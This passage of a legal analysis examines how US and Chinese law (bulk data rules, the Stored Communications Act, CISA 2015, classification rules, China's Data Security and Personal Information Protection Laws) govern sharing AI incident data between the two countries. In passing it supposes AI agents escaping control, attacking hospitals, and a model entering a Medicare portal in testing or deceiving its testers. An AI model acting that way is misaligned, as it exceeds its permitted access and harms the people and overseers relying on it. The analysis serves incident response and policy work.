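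Existing contracts are a more practical problem. For example, an American cloud company's engineer in Shanghai might need to read the logs to stop a runaway agent. Because she has access through an employment agreement, the security requirements apply if the logs exceed a threshold. It may be easier for the company to send the file to a Chinese ministry for free than to show it to its own employee. An exemption for transfers within a corporate group covers routine administration, including "risk management", which a lawyer could argue includes incident response. The exemption does not cover research and development.

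#### Exemptions and licences

The most useful exemption is for official US government business. It covers federal employees, contractors and grantees, and transactions under any "other agreement" with the government. A Treasury official can therefore send bulk logs through the incident channel without a Justice Department licence. As with OFAC's licence for official business, an informal Treasury request might not be enough to cover a company.

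Transfers that an international agreement requires or authorises are also exempt. The rule's list of such agreements includes the US–China agreements on legal assistance in criminal cases and on science and technology. Unlisted agreements could also qualify, but the September understanding on AI incidents was only political, so it would be a weak basis for this exemption. The science and technology agreement is not much better, because the two countries limited it to basic research when they renewed it in December 2024.

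Like OFAC's sanctions, the rule exempts "informational materials", but it specifically excludes technical and functional data, so most logs would not qualify.

If a transfer needs a licence, the Justice Department aims to answer within 45 days of receiving the application and any extra information it requests. The State, Commerce and Homeland Security Departments must also agree to the licence. The Justice Department presumes it will refuse, but it gives "an emergency or imminent threat to public safety or national security" as an example of what might lead it to approve an application. It can also issue a general licence for a class of senders.

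A company can ask the department for a formal opinion on whether the rule covers its plans, and the department tries to reply within 30 days. But it gives opinions only on actual transactions with named parties, so a company preparing for a future incident cannot use this procedure to find out whether the rule would apply.

The maximum civil penalty in the department's 2025 guidance is the greater of $368,136 or twice the value of the transaction. Wilful violations can carry up to 20 years in prison. Unlike OFAC, the department penalises only people who knew, or reasonably should have known, what they were doing.

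### The data broker act of 2024

The Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act bars data brokers from making sensitive data about Americans available to China, Iran, North Korea or Russia, or to companies these countries control. It has no minimum volume, so it applies even to a single person's record. Sensitive data includes private communications, which are common in AI transcripts.

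However, a data broker is roughly a company that provides data about people in exchange for something of value and did not collect the data directly from them. An AI developer collects transcripts directly from its users, so it is not a broker for those transcripts, and an unpaid transfer also falls outside the definition. A security contractor that holds logs from dozens of clients is closer to the definition, but its clients pay it to protect their networks, and the act excludes services in which the data are not the product. The act would therefore rarely block an emergency transfer.

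Where the act does apply, it is less flexible than the bulk data rule because, as the Justice Department notes, it provides no licences or advisory opinions. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the act and could decide not to bring a case, but a company would have no promise of that beforehand. The act does let a broker send a person's data at that person's request.

### The Stored Communications Act

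The Stored Communications Act limits what email, cloud and similar services may disclose about their customers. It covers services offered to the public, so a hospital can usually share its own internal logs without violating the act, although health privacy law may still apply. The act generally doesn't cover logs from a developer's internal tests, like the exercise in which OpenAI's model entered the Medicare portal, because they contain no customer's messages.

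It is less clear how the act applies to chatbots, because Congress wrote it in 1986 with email and rented computer time in mind. An AI company might argue that its users address their messages to the company itself, and the recipient of a message may disclose it. The act's protection for stored data might also not cover conversations if the company's terms let it use them for other purposes, such as training. A cautious company would still assume that the act protects its users' conversations, especially if they include emails or files that an AI agent handled for them.

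The act treats the content of messages and records about customers very differently.

#### Message content

Content includes a message's "substance, purport, or meaning", so a company cannot avoid the act by paraphrasing what a user wrote. It can still describe what its agent did to other people's computers. To disclose the content itself, it needs an exception, and three are especially relevant to AI incidents:

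- The user consents. This works well if the user is a victim who wants help, but not if the user is the attacker.
- The disclosure is necessary to protect the provider's own rights or property. This could cover an agent that is attacking the provider's servers, and the recipient may be foreign. It is much less help if the agent is attacking a Chinese hospital.
- The provider believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay.

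The third exception allows disclosure only to a "governmental entity", which the act defines as a US federal, state or local body. If a patient in Shanghai were in danger, the provider could use it to send the messages to a US agency such as the FBI, but not to the Shanghai police. The exception also requires a danger to life or health, so it would not cover an agent that was only stealing money or copying another company's model.

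#### Customer records

The Stored Communications Act restricts providers from giving customer records, such as names, login times and the internet addresses a customer used, to a "governmental entity" but lets them give these records to anyone else. A Chinese ministry does not meet the act's definition of a governmental entity, so an American provider may give it a customer's login history without an emergency or a court order. The provider would need a legal basis to give the same history to the FBI.

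Congress was worried about surveillance by American authorities, and the definition favours Chinese ministries over the FBI as a presumably unintended side effect. This is useful for sharing incident data, because login times and addresses are often enough to trace an attack. The company would still have to comply with its privacy policy and any other law that covers the data.

#### Requests from China without a CLOUD Act agreement

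The CLOUD Act of 2018 created a faster way for some foreign governments to get message content in serious criminal cases. If a country has an agreement with the United States under the act, its authorities can send an order directly to an American provider. The United Kingdom and Australia have such agreements, but China does not.

China is very unlikely to get such an agreement. The US attorney general would have to certify, with the secretary of state's agreement, that Chinese law gives robust protection to privacy and civil liberties, and Congress would then have 180 days to block the agreement. Even if it took effect, the agreement would cover only orders in criminal investigations, so it would not let a company share messages voluntarily after an accident.

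China can instead use its 2000 agreement with the United States on legal assistance in criminal cases:

1. The Chinese Ministry of Justice sends a request to the US Justice Department.
2. The department checks that the request meets the agreement's conditions, and it can refuse on grounds such as national security.
3. For message content, an American prosecutor normally asks a judge for a warrant, which requires evidence of a probable crime.
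4. The provider gives the data to the American authorities, who send them to China.

In 2013 a review group appointed by President Obama estimated that foreign requests of this kind took about ten months on average. That may be acceptable for a trial, but it is too long to help stop an AI agent that is still running.

A company can act much faster by giving the messages to the FBI under the emergency exception and letting the government decide what to tell Beijing. The Stored Communications Act regulates providers and generally does not control what an agency does next. The Privacy Act of 1974 limits what agencies may disclose about US citizens and permanent residents, with exceptions that include one for urgent threats to someone's health or safety. No official can waive the Stored Communications Act to let a company send the messages directly to China, so the incident channel may be the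 only quick lawful route for message content.

### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA, also the initials of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency) encourages companies to voluntarily share information about cyber threats with the US government and with each other. It protects them from liability, including under antitrust law, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). It also exempts what they share from public records requests and preserves legal privileges, as Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* explains.

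The protection covers defensive measures and "cyber threat indicators", such as malicious internet addresses, methods of attack and descriptions of software flaws. Before sharing an indicator, a company must remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat. Because of these limits, the act gives little protection to companies that share full transcripts.

Many AI incidents would fit these definitions, since an AI agent that breaks into a network poses much the same threat as a human hacker. The definitions probably would not cover a model that deceived its testers without affecting anyone's security. Michael Daniel, who leads an association of companies that exchange threat intelligence, told Roll Call that the existing text could cover much of what AI requires. He still wanted Congress to add newer problems such as distillation attacks.

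#### Sharing with foreign powers

The act authorises companies to share indicators with the federal government and with "non-federal entities", but it excludes foreign powers from that term. It uses US surveillance law's definition of a foreign power, which covers foreign governments and organisations they direct and control. An American company that sends indicators to China's national incident team therefore gets no protection from the act, and it probably gets none if it sends them to a state-controlled telecoms company.

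The exclusion leaves the company subject to ordinary law but does not make the transfer illegal. The risk of a lawsuit over sharing a short list of malicious addresses is small. It is larger if the company wrongly identifies a customer as the source of an attack.

A private Chinese security firm is not automatically a foreign power, so the act may protect an American company that sends it indicators. The act also authorises sharing "notwithstanding any other provision of law". Read literally, this could override export controls and sanctions when the recipient is a private Chinese firm, but relying on that argument against OFAC would be risky.

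Companies can also share information with Washington under the act's protection and let officials warn other governments. Mondaq's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September But Then What* credits the act with helping the response to the Chinese hacking campaign Salt Typhoon. It reports that cooperation between companies and agencies led to information reaching 80 other countries whose networks were also targets. The case shows that information from private companies can reach many governments through official channels, but the article does not show that this depended on the act. Countries that China has hacked are also much easier partners for the US than China would be.

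#### Whether the act is in force

The act is in force as of early December 2026 but expires on 11 December unless Congress extends it again. It first expired on 30 September 2025 and remained lapsed until 12 November, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026). It lapsed again for several days after 30 January 2026. Congress then renewed it until 30 September 2026, and the current stopgap funding bill extended it to 11 December, according to Defense One's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026).

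A longer renewal has support from both parties, but Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has blocked it. He wants the law to bar officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Banks, utilities and other industries have asked Congress to extend the protections through 2035 in the annual defence bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). House members introduced a bill on 8 December for a stopgap extension of the act (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*).

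If the act lapses, companies may still share information, but new sharing loses the act's protection. Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing without a long-term renewal, though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations from starting. His group's members already had procedures and some trust in each other. An AI company that is only now deciding how to report incidents is more likely to be discouraged than they are.

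### Classified information

Classification mainly affects information the government gets from spying, intercepted messages or allied agencies, including most intelligence on who is responsible for an incident. A company's own logs do not become classified merely because they describe a serious incident.

A federal employee who gives classified information to a foreign official commits a crime unless the president or the head of the employee's agency has authorised it. Agency heads delegate routine decisions to foreign disclosure officers. An agency that received the information from another agency will normally also need that agency's consent, so a Treasury official who has read a National Security Agency report can't simply repeat it to He Lifeng. An interagency committee sets the policy for disclosing military secrets, and the director of national intelligence sets it for intelligence.

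The procedures for releasing classified information to China have no fixed waiting period. The president can approve a release at once, and an agency head can quickly approve one for the agency's own information. The executive order on classified information also lets an agency head disclose it to people who would not normally qualify, when necessary to respond to an imminent threat to life or to defend the country. The order does not limit these emergency disclosures to Americans, but officials would probably prefer the ordinary release procedure for China.

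American intelligence agencies also have a "duty to warn" under a 2015 directive. An agency that learns of an impending intentional killing, serious injury or kidnapping must warn the intended victims, including foreigners, subject to some exceptions. The United States used this policy in March 2024 to warn Russia of a planned terrorist attack in Moscow, despite the war in Ukraine. The duty could also apply if an agency learned that a criminal was about to use an AI agent to shut down ventilators in a Chinese hospital. It probably would not apply if the agent was likely to shut them down by accident, because the directive concerns intentional harm, but officials could still choose to send a warning.

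#### Writing a warning without revealing its source

Intelligence agencies often write a "tearline", a short version of a secret report that leaves out how they learned the information. The name comes from printed reports, where the part that was safe to share sat below a line so that a reader could tear it off.

Suppose an American agency intercepts a message from a criminal boasting that his AI agent has entered the networks of 12 hospitals in Guangdong and will lock their computers on Friday. If the US government repeats the number and the day in a warning, somebody may work out which conversation it intercepted. A safer warning might read: "An AI agent may have access to hospital networks in southern China and could disrupt them within days. Check remote-access accounts for unusual logins." The hospitals can act on this without knowing who the criminal is.

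Officials can sometimes do better by finding the same facts in an unclassified source. If an American security company has independently seen the agent's internet addresses, the government can send those addresses and cite the company's data. Doing so reveals nothing about the intercept unless the timing or choice of addresses exposes it.

The recipient of a vague warning can't easily judge whether to believe it. Three days before gunmen killed more than 140 people at a Moscow concert hall in March 2024, Vladimir Putin publicly dismissed Western warnings of an attack as blackmail. Chinese officials might similarly dismiss an unexplained American message about their hospitals, particularly if US officials asked them to shut down important computers. More detail would make the message more convincing, but the agency that obtained the information may refuse to release it.

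## China's approval rule for giving data to foreign authorities

Anyone in China who wants to give data stored there to a foreign court or law-enforcement body needs official approval first. The rule does not bind the Chinese government, which can send the same data through the incident channel. The rule is a much bigger problem for a Chinese laboratory that wants to contact an American agency directly. The law has no exception for emergencies and does not name the office that gives approval. The one procedure with a published deadline allows 60 days or more.

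### The three articles

The rule began with a criminal law measure, the International Criminal Judicial Assistance Law, which China adopted on 26 October 2018, according to NPC Observer's *International Criminal Justice Assistance Law of the People’s Republic of China*. China Justice Observer's *China Laws Portal* explains that the law covers help in foreign criminal cases, such as collecting evidence, arranging witnesses and freezing property. Under Article 4, nobody in China may give a foreign country evidence or other help of this kind without the competent authority's consent.

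The Data Security Law (DSL) extended this idea well beyond criminal cases when it took effect on 1 September 2021. The first sentence of Article 36 requires the Chinese authorities to handle requests from foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies under Chinese law and China's treaties, or on the principle of equality and reciprocity. The second forbids organisations and individuals in China to give data stored there to "any overseas judicial or law enforcement body" (National People's Congress, *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China*, official English version) without approval.

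Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL), in force since 1 November 2021, applies almost the same wording to personal information. Prighter's *Article 41* provides the article in English.

| | 2018 law, Article 4 | DSL, Article 36 | PIPL, Article 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs approval | Institutions, organisations and individuals in China | Organisations and individuals in China | Whoever decides why and how to process the personal data |
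| What they may not give | Evidence and other help in criminal cases | Any data stored in China | Personal information stored in China |
| To whom | Foreign countries | Foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies | Foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies |
| Highest fine for an organisation | None in the law | 5 million yuan | 50 million yuan or 5 percent of the previous year's revenue |

Fines for breaking Article 36 start at 100,000 yuan for an organisation and 10,000 yuan for the people responsible, according to *How would the Data Security Law Impact Cross-Border Compliance Investigations and Litigations?* (Zhou, Li and Chen, 2021). If the consequences are serious, the organisation can also lose its business licence, and an individual can be fined up to 500,000 yuan. Zhou and colleagues think the individuals at risk include IT managers, data protection officers and heads of legal departments.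 These people would have to approve a message to the FBI about an AI incident.

The maximum DSL fine was worth about $770,000 in 2021, which a large AI company could easily afford. The threat to its licence is more serious. There seems to be no published case of Chinese authorities fining anyone under the DSL for this offence, so it is hard to say how much risk a company would be taking.

### Who and what the rule covers

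The rule covers American organisations and individuals in China. If an AI agent attacks an American carmaker's factory in Shanghai, the factory's IT manager needs approval before sending its logs to the FBI, even though the company is the victim.

The article's first sentence makes the competent authorities responsible for handling foreign requests, so a ministry acting as the competent authority does not need separate approval. State-owned companies and public universities still need approval because they are organisations. China's national incident team, CNCERT, is a borderline case. It describes itself as non-governmental but works under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), one of the likely approvers, so it could probably get an answer faster than anyone else outside a ministry.

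The Chinese government may also learn of an incident quickly. Under 2025 rules, network operators must report a "relatively severe" data breach to the CAC within four hours of discovering it (Yin, Deng and colleagues, *Cybersecurity 2026*, 2026). A Chinese company's fastest lawful way to warn the US government may therefore be to file this report and ask the Chinese government to pass it on, though the company can't make it do so.

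The rule covers every kind of incident data. The DSL defines data as any record of information, in electronic or other form, and Article 36 doesn't distinguish between sensitive and harmless records, so it applies equally to a list of malicious internet addresses and to model weights.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that Article 36 generally does not apply to data that a company generates in China but collects and stores directly abroad. If a Chinese developer runs its model for foreign customers on servers in Singapore and keeps the logs there, it could probably give those logs to an American agency without approval under this article. It would need approval to hand over logs from its servers in Beijing. Zhou and colleagues think a Chinese company would still need approval even if it first copied the Beijing logs to Singapore.

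The law does not define "stored in China". Gibson Dunn (2021) noted that, read literally, the wording could stop a foreigner living in China from giving information about herself to her own government. The firm also asked whether the rule covers a lawyer's or technician's report that is merely based on data stored in China. Most useful incident reports would be of this kind.

A telephone call may be safer than an email, because an engineer who tells an American official from memory that an agent has escaped does not hand over a record. But if the official is investigating a crime, the call could still be "assistance" under the 2018 law. Beijing seems unlikely to punish someone for a short warning that prevented a disaster, but a company lawyer would have to rely on that judgement, because neither Article 36 nor Article 41 has an exception for danger to life. The PIPL lets companies process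 personal data without consent in some emergencies, but they still need approval under Article 41.

### Which American agencies count

China has not published a list of the foreign bodies it counts as "judicial or law enforcement". The rule clearly covers the FBI and the federal courts, but it is harder to tell whether it covers the agencies most likely to deal with an AI incident.

Lawyers have read the phrase in two main ways. Zhou and colleagues think that, taken literally, it could cover any part of the US executive branch. The Chinese term for law enforcement, 执法, supports a fairly broad reading, because it includes inspections and fines by ordinary regulators as well as police work. Yin and colleagues instead describe the article as covering data given to foreign governments or courts "in connection with law enforcement or judicial proceedings". Under that description, the purpose of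 the transfer matters more than which agency receives the data.

| American body | Reason to treat it as law enforcement | Reason not to |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury Department | It fines companies for breaking sanctions and has its own criminal investigators | Its officials would be using the incident channel for diplomacy |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency | It can issue subpoenas to identify the owners of vulnerable devices, and its parent department includes several police agencies | Its main work is giving warnings and advice |
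| Center for AI Standards and Innovation | It belongs to the Commerce Department, which also investigates export crimes | It tests models and has no power to punish anyone |

The argument for excluding the AI testing center from the rule is the strongest. The DSL names judicial and law-enforcement bodies, although China's legislators could have written "foreign governments", and the 2018 law refers to foreign countries in general. The legislators presumably meant to leave some other bodies out. The center is a good candidate because it tests models and cannot fine anyone.

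Reporting to the Treasury is much riskier for a Chinese company, because the Treasury runs American financial sanctions as well as the hotline. Even the testing center could pass a file to Commerce's export-control officials. A Chinese laboratory that described how an incident happened might reveal that it had used restricted American chips. Chinese officials would have good reason to worry about this, whatever the phrase legally means.

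A cautious lawyer in Beijing would probably treat all three as covered, because the company bears the consequences of a wrong judgment and the law provides no quick way to get an official answer.

### Warnings that nobody requested

Earlier drafts of the DSL covered only data that a foreign authority had requested. The final text dropped this condition, and Zhou and colleagues conclude that the ban now also covers volunteered data. They give the example of a company that reports its own suspected bribery to the American authorities.

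The drafting history points clearly to the second sentence of Article 36 covering data that foreign agencies have not requested, because legislators deleted the words that would have limited it to requests. There is some support for the narrower reading. Chen (2025), in *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*, paraphrases the article as a ban on giving data to foreign agencies "as requested", but offers no argument for this. One could argue that because the first sentence of the article is about requests, the second should be read that way too.

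Official practice under the 2018 law also suggests that the approval rule covers evidence given voluntarily. In April 2024, seven Chinese bodies, including the Supreme People's Court and the Ministries of Justice, Public Security and State Security, issued trial provisions for applying that law, according to Liao, a lawyer at the firm Han Kun. The provisions include a separate approval procedure for people who want to volunteer evidence. A company that notices its AI agent attacking an American hospital should therefore assume that it needs approval to send the FBI its logs, even if it is the first to report the attack.

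### Data that an American company passes on

A Chinese company might prefer to send its logs to the American company that its AI agent attacked, since Article 36 does not mention private recipients. But the American company may then call the FBI, and American law encourages it to share signs of an attack with the government.

Jones Day's *China's New Data Security Law Restricts Cross-Border Transfers of All Data* says it is unclear whether the rule covers data given to a private party for use in a foreign court. Some American judges have held that it does not, because in US civil cases the opposing party requests the documents, not the court. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Applying China’s Personal Information Protection Law to U.S. Discovery Requests* calls this argument weak, since the opposing party usually wants to show the documents to the court.

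The Chinese law firm Jingtian & Gongcheng warns against sending evidence for criminal cases through a foreign affiliate or lawyer to avoid the approval procedure. Its article *Law and Practice of Outbound Transfer of Litigation Evidence* (CTILS, 2025) argues that the 2018 law applies whenever the true purpose of the transfer is to serve a foreign criminal case.

If purpose is the test, an honest technical exchange probably does not break Article 36. A Chinese developer that sends a victim's engineers the addresses its agent used, so that they can block it, is trying to stop an attack, and would not break the rule merely because the victim might later talk to the FBI. The risk of a violation is higher if the developer knows that an investigation is under way, or if the victim's first email copies an FBI agent.

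A contract could help a little if the recipient promised to use the data only for repairs and to warn the sender before giving them to any authority. The CAC's standard contract for exporting personal data already requires foreign recipients to tell the sender about government requests for the data. But an American company cannot promise to disobey a subpoena, and in some investigations a court may forbid it from telling anyone about the subpoena.

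### Who approves, and how long it takes

Five years after the DSL took effect, its text is still the only general guide to approval, and it doesn't specify which authority grants it. Yin and colleagues infer from industry-specific rules that approval will involve at least one of the CAC, the Ministry of Justice and the company's industry regulator. An AI developer would probably start with the CAC, but a hospital or a bank would have a different regulator.

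Criminal cases have the clearest procedure. The 2024 provisions set up a review office under the Ministry of Justice, and CTILS describes three ways in which evidence can reach a foreign authority:

1. The foreign government asks through official channels. The Ministry of Justice checks the request and passes it to the body responsible, such as the Ministry of Public Security, which reviews it and sends it to a local agency to carry out.
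2. The foreign authority contacts a company in China directly. The company has 30 days to report this to the review office, which decides whether to insist on a formal request. The company may not hand over the evidence in the meantime.
3. The company wants to volunteer evidence. It applies to the review office, which has 60 days from accepting the application to decide. The office can take longer if the case is complex or it needs to consult other bodies.

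The third procedure fits an AI incident badly, partly because of the 60 days and partly because it is meant for people protecting their own rights or interests. A company whose model has been stolen would qualify, but one that only wants to help an American hospital might have to argue that it is protecting itself from a lawsuit. The application must also describe the evidence and the case, explain how the recipient will use and protect the data, and include the opinion of the company's regulator if it has one. A company could write most of this in a day, but it can't control how long the regulator takes.

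The procedure's one advantage is that, according to CTILS, a company with the review office's approval does not also have to go through the CAC's separate export procedures.

No such procedure exists for incidents that involve no crime. If an AI agent accidentally causes a blackout, the 2018 law may not apply, but the DSL still does if the recipient counts as a law-enforcement body. The company would then have to work out which office to ask for approval, and that office would have no deadline to respond.

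Before 2023, companies that wanted to give evidence to a foreign court in a civil lawsuit applied to a centre at the Ministry of Justice, which reviewed the documents together with the Supreme People's Court and the CAC. By July 2025 the centre had told the law firm Jingtian & Gongcheng that it no longer took such applications. Evidence that contains no state secrets now goes through the ordinary export procedures, and below certain volumes it needs no approval. This is surprising because a foreign court is plainly a "judicial" body under Article 36. Chinese officials evidently feel able to loosen the rule in practice without changing its text. They could do the same for AI incidents, but they could also tighten the rule again without changing the text.

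### Rules on foreign jurisdiction from 2025 and 2026

China also has rules to counter foreign governments that, in its view, apply their laws too far beyond their borders. These rules matter mostly when an American agency demands incident data, and much less when a Chinese company volunteers the data.

The State Council, China's cabinet, issued the first of the recent regulations in March 2025 to implement the country's 2021 law against foreign sanctions. It lets the authorities forbid data transfers to foreign organisations that China has sanctioned, according to Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Regulations on Countering Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026). The firm counted more than 100 organisations and individuals that China added to its sanctions lists in 2025. A Chinese company would therefore need to check China's lists before sending logs to an American security contractor,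 much as an American company has to check the Entity List.

The second is Decree 835, which the State Council published in April 2026. It forbids anyone to carry out, or help carry out, a foreign measure that counts as "improper extraterritorial jurisdiction". The Ministry of Justice leads in deciding which measures qualify. One factor is whether the foreign country has an appropriate connection to the conduct it wants to regulate, according to Xinhua's *Regulations of the People's Republic of China on Countering Foreign Improper Extraterritorial* (2026).

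The ministry has used the decree against demands for information at least twice. On 15 May and 19 August 2026, it declared certain European Union investigative measures improper in cases about subsidies to the Chinese companies Nuctech and JD.com. CMS's *State Council Decree 835* points out that the ministry did not try to stop the EU's investigation with its August announcement. The announcement mainly limited what Chinese companies could send to the EU, but it did not specify which information was off limits. Suppliers and customers who help answer the EU's questions may also be affected.

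The ministry could treat an American subpoena for a Chinese laboratory's logs in the same way. The United States would have a better argument than the EU if the laboratory's AI agent had attacked an American hospital, because the harm would have happened in the United States. A request for help that the laboratory could refuse would be safer than a subpoena, because the ministry would find it hard to describe as an exercise of jurisdiction.

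A Chinese company can apply to the ministry for permission to comply with an improper measure, but CMS knew of no public example of this. The decree also exposes foreign companies to restrictions if they "promote" such a measure. Morgan Lewis thinks "promote" could cover urging others to comply, so an American AI company that pressed its Chinese partner to answer a subpoena might risk such restrictions. When CMS wrote, China had not publicly put anyone on the decree's new list of "malicious" entities.

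Article 4 of the decree could be useful in an emergency. If both countries claim jurisdiction over the same conduct, it allows them to settle the matter through diplomatic channels or talks between the responsible agencies. The incident channel would be an obvious place to do that.

### The dispute over Chinese companies' auditors

The best-known dispute over Chinese approval concerned audit papers. Since 2002 American law has required the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which supervises auditors, to inspect every firm that audits companies listed in the United States. For more than a decade China did not let it fully inspect such firms on the mainland or in Hong Kong, citing sovereignty and state secrets. A 2013 agreement provided for sharing papers for particular investigations, but the PCAOB found China's cooperation under it inadequate.

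Both countries then passed laws that made compromise harder. In March 2020 a revised Chinese securities law took effect, forbidding people to send securities documents abroad without regulators' approval. In December 2020 Congress voted to ban trading in a company's shares if the PCAOB could not inspect its auditor for three years in a row. The DSL followed in 2021, and Gibson Dunn expected it to make the audit papers even harder to obtain.

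The two sides reached an agreement on 26 August 2022, when about 200 Chinese companies faced removal from American stock exchanges. It let the PCAOB choose which firms and audits to inspect, see complete audit papers and interview staff. China's regulators said the papers would pass through them and they would take part in the interviews. For some sensitive material, such as personal data, the inspectors could view the papers but not copy them.

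More than 30 PCAOB staff then worked in Hong Kong from September to November. On 15 December, less than four months after the signing, the board announced that it had obtained complete access. The dispute had begun well over ten years earlier.

For AI incidents, the most encouraging part is that the audit papers could be transferred without changing the DSL. Once Beijing wanted the transfers to happen, its regulators acted as the competent authority and the papers were handed over. But it took the threat of large financial losses to persuade Beijing, and there is no comparable threat to push it to share incident data. Audit papers also describe the previous year's accounts, so a wait of a few weeks harmed nobody.

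### Requests under the 2000 legal assistance agreement

The 2000 agreement on legal assistance in criminal cases lets either country request evidence from the other. When American prosecutors want evidence from China, the US Justice Department sends a request to the Chinese Ministry of Justice, which handles it by the first of the three procedures above. Approval under this agreement satisfies the DSL because the evidence comes through the Chinese authorities.

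China has a poor record of answering US requests under the two countries' legal assistance agreement. In 2019 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld fines of $50,000 a day on three Chinese banks that had refused to produce records for an investigation into North Korean finances. The banks argued that prosecutors should have requested the records through the agreement. The Justice Department replied that China had answered only a minority of its requests for bank records over the previous decade, often late or incompletely, and the courts accepted that another request would probably be futile. Bank records about North Korea are politically sensitive, so China may have responded somewhat better to ordinary requests.

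The agreement also depends on politics. On 5 August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, China suspended cooperation with the United States on legal assistance in criminal cases, along with climate talks and several military contacts. Three weeks later it signed the audit agreement. China was evidently willing to stop sharing data in protest, but also to share it during a diplomatic crisis when it badly wanted the result. The two countries have since resumed cooperation against illegal drugs, but public information doesn't make clear how far ordinary legal assistance has recovered.

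### How American courts have treated the articles

Chinese companies have often relied on these articles in American lawsuits, where each side must normally give the other its relevant documents. The judge first decides whether the foreign law forbids the disclosure and, if it does, whether to order it anyway. In making the second decision, judges weigh the interests of both countries, how important the documents are, how specific the request is, where the documents come from and whether there is another way to get the information. This is called a comity analysis, comity being the respect that courts show to other countries' laws.

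#### Cadence and Owen

In *Cadence v. Syntronic* (2022), an American software company accused a Chinese firm of using its programs without a licence and wanted to inspect the firm's computers. A magistrate judge in California ordered the firm to send the computers to the United States. The PIPL lets companies process personal data without consent when necessary for "statutory duties or obligations". The judge held that these include duties under American law. A New York judge followed the same reasoning in *Owen v. Elastos Foundation* (2023), which partly concerned email that a company kept on Google's servers outside China.

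The reasoning seems to have a gap. As Transnational Litigation Blog argues, the exception removes only the need for the individual's consent, whereas Article 41 requires the Chinese state's approval. The Californian judge had less chance to address this because, according to Winston & Strawn's *When US Discovery Meets China's New Data and Privacy Laws*, neither party raised Article 41.

#### DiDi

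The lawsuit against DiDi, a Chinese ride-hailing company, is more informative because DiDi asked for approval. Shareholders requested documents on 22 May 2024, and DiDi found more than 40,000 and submitted them to the Chinese authorities. Judge Kaplan (2025) recounts in *In re DiDi Global Inc. Securities Litigation* that DiDi then produced about 37,000 in full and 1,500 with parts blacked out, and withheld about 2,100. DiDi delivered its lists of withheld and blacked-out documents on 16 December 2024, almost seven months after the request.

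The Chinese authorities approved about nine in ten documents without changes. That is more than the text of Article 36 might suggest, so they seem to use the rule to filter documents rather than to block them all. Seven months is only a rough guide to how long a review takes, because it includes the time DiDi spent searching its files and objecting to some of the requests. A single incident log would take much less time to review, but it might contain more sensitive material than a company's old emails.

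The judge had ordered DiDi in January 2025 to let a company witness testify, finding it unclear whether Chinese law forbade the testimony. In March, he declined for the moment to order DiDi to produce the documents. The authorities had specifically objected to their disclosure, so he accepted that Chinese law prohibited it. But he did not accept DiDi's claim that Chinese law also prevented it from describing the documents in more detail. DiDi's list of withheld documents described almost every item as "government information".

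In a later ruling on written questions, the court again found that Chinese law probably barred DiDi from answering. The court still ordered DiDi to answer a question about Chinese inquiries into its data security, according to HaystackID's *Addressing Cross-Border Discovery*. It refused to order an answer to a broader question about meetings with Chinese agencies on subjects that included national security.

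Judges in other cases have given Chinese law less weight. King & Wood Mallesons' *US Federal Court Rules That PRC Secrecy Laws Are Insufficient Basis* describes a case in which the court found that the defendants had offered "only speculation" that China would punish them. Kaplan likewise noted that DiDi did not seem to have suffered for largely complying with his January order. This is modest evidence that Chinese authorities tolerate some disclosure when foreign authorities compel it.

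A company that volunteers incident data can't count on the same tolerance, because no foreign judge has forced it to act. An American court order is a slow way to get logs, and it has little force against a Chinese laboratory with no American business to lose. These cases were all between private parties. According to Pade and Dieselman (2022), in *Enforcement Update*, American courts had not ruled as of June 2022 on whether the articles could block the production of documents in a criminal case or in a civil case brought by the government.

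### Reciprocity

If no treaty covers a foreign request, Article 36 requires the Chinese authorities to handle it on the principle of equality and reciprocity. Roughly, this means China should treat another country's requests as that country treats China's. Jones Day expects the authorities to consider how the country has handled China's requests when deciding whether to approve a transfer.

The enforcement of court judgments shows how reciprocity can develop between the two countries without a treaty on the subject. In 2009 a federal court in California enforced a Chinese court's judgment against an American helicopter maker. Eight years later, in 2017, a court in Wuhan enforced a Californian judgment and cited the earlier American case as proof of reciprocity.

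China already has grievances that could affect how it handles American requests for AI incident data. Chinese requests for evidence in the United States have often taken many months, and American export controls and sanctions keep some information from the Chinese organisations that would analyse it. A Chinese official who wanted to delay an American request could cite these grievances and would be applying the law as written, while one who wanted to help could cite any useful warning the United States had already sent. Early warnings about small incidents could therefore have some legal value for the country that sends them, as well as building trust.

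The principle also makes vague requests less likely to succeed. If the US Treasury asks Beijing for the complete logs of a Chinese agent, Beijing will probably ask what US officials would send if the agent were American. Under current US law, they could promise a warning and a list of internet addresses within hours, but could promise users' messages quickly only if someone's life was in danger and the provider chose to hand them over.

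## China's controls on important data, secrets, software flaws and technology

A Chinese company can avoid the rule requiring approval to share data with foreign authorities by sending its incident data to a private American firm. China's rules on data exports, software flaws, secrets and technology still apply, because they cover every foreign recipient, but most would allow a short warning. The ban on telling most foreigners about undisclosed software flaws is the hardest to work around, since it has no exception for emergencies. The company may also have to report the incident to the Chinese government within four hours, so the government could know a great deal before the company may lawfully tell an American victim.

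### Important data and core data

The DSL sorts data by how much harm a leak could do. Important data are data whose leak could harm national security, the economy or the public. Core data, a smaller and more sensitive category, concern national security, the lifelines of the economy, important parts of people's livelihoods and major public interests. A company that breaks the rules on core data can be fined up to 10 million yuan and lose its business licence. China has no general public procedure for exporting core data, so a company should assume that it can't export them.

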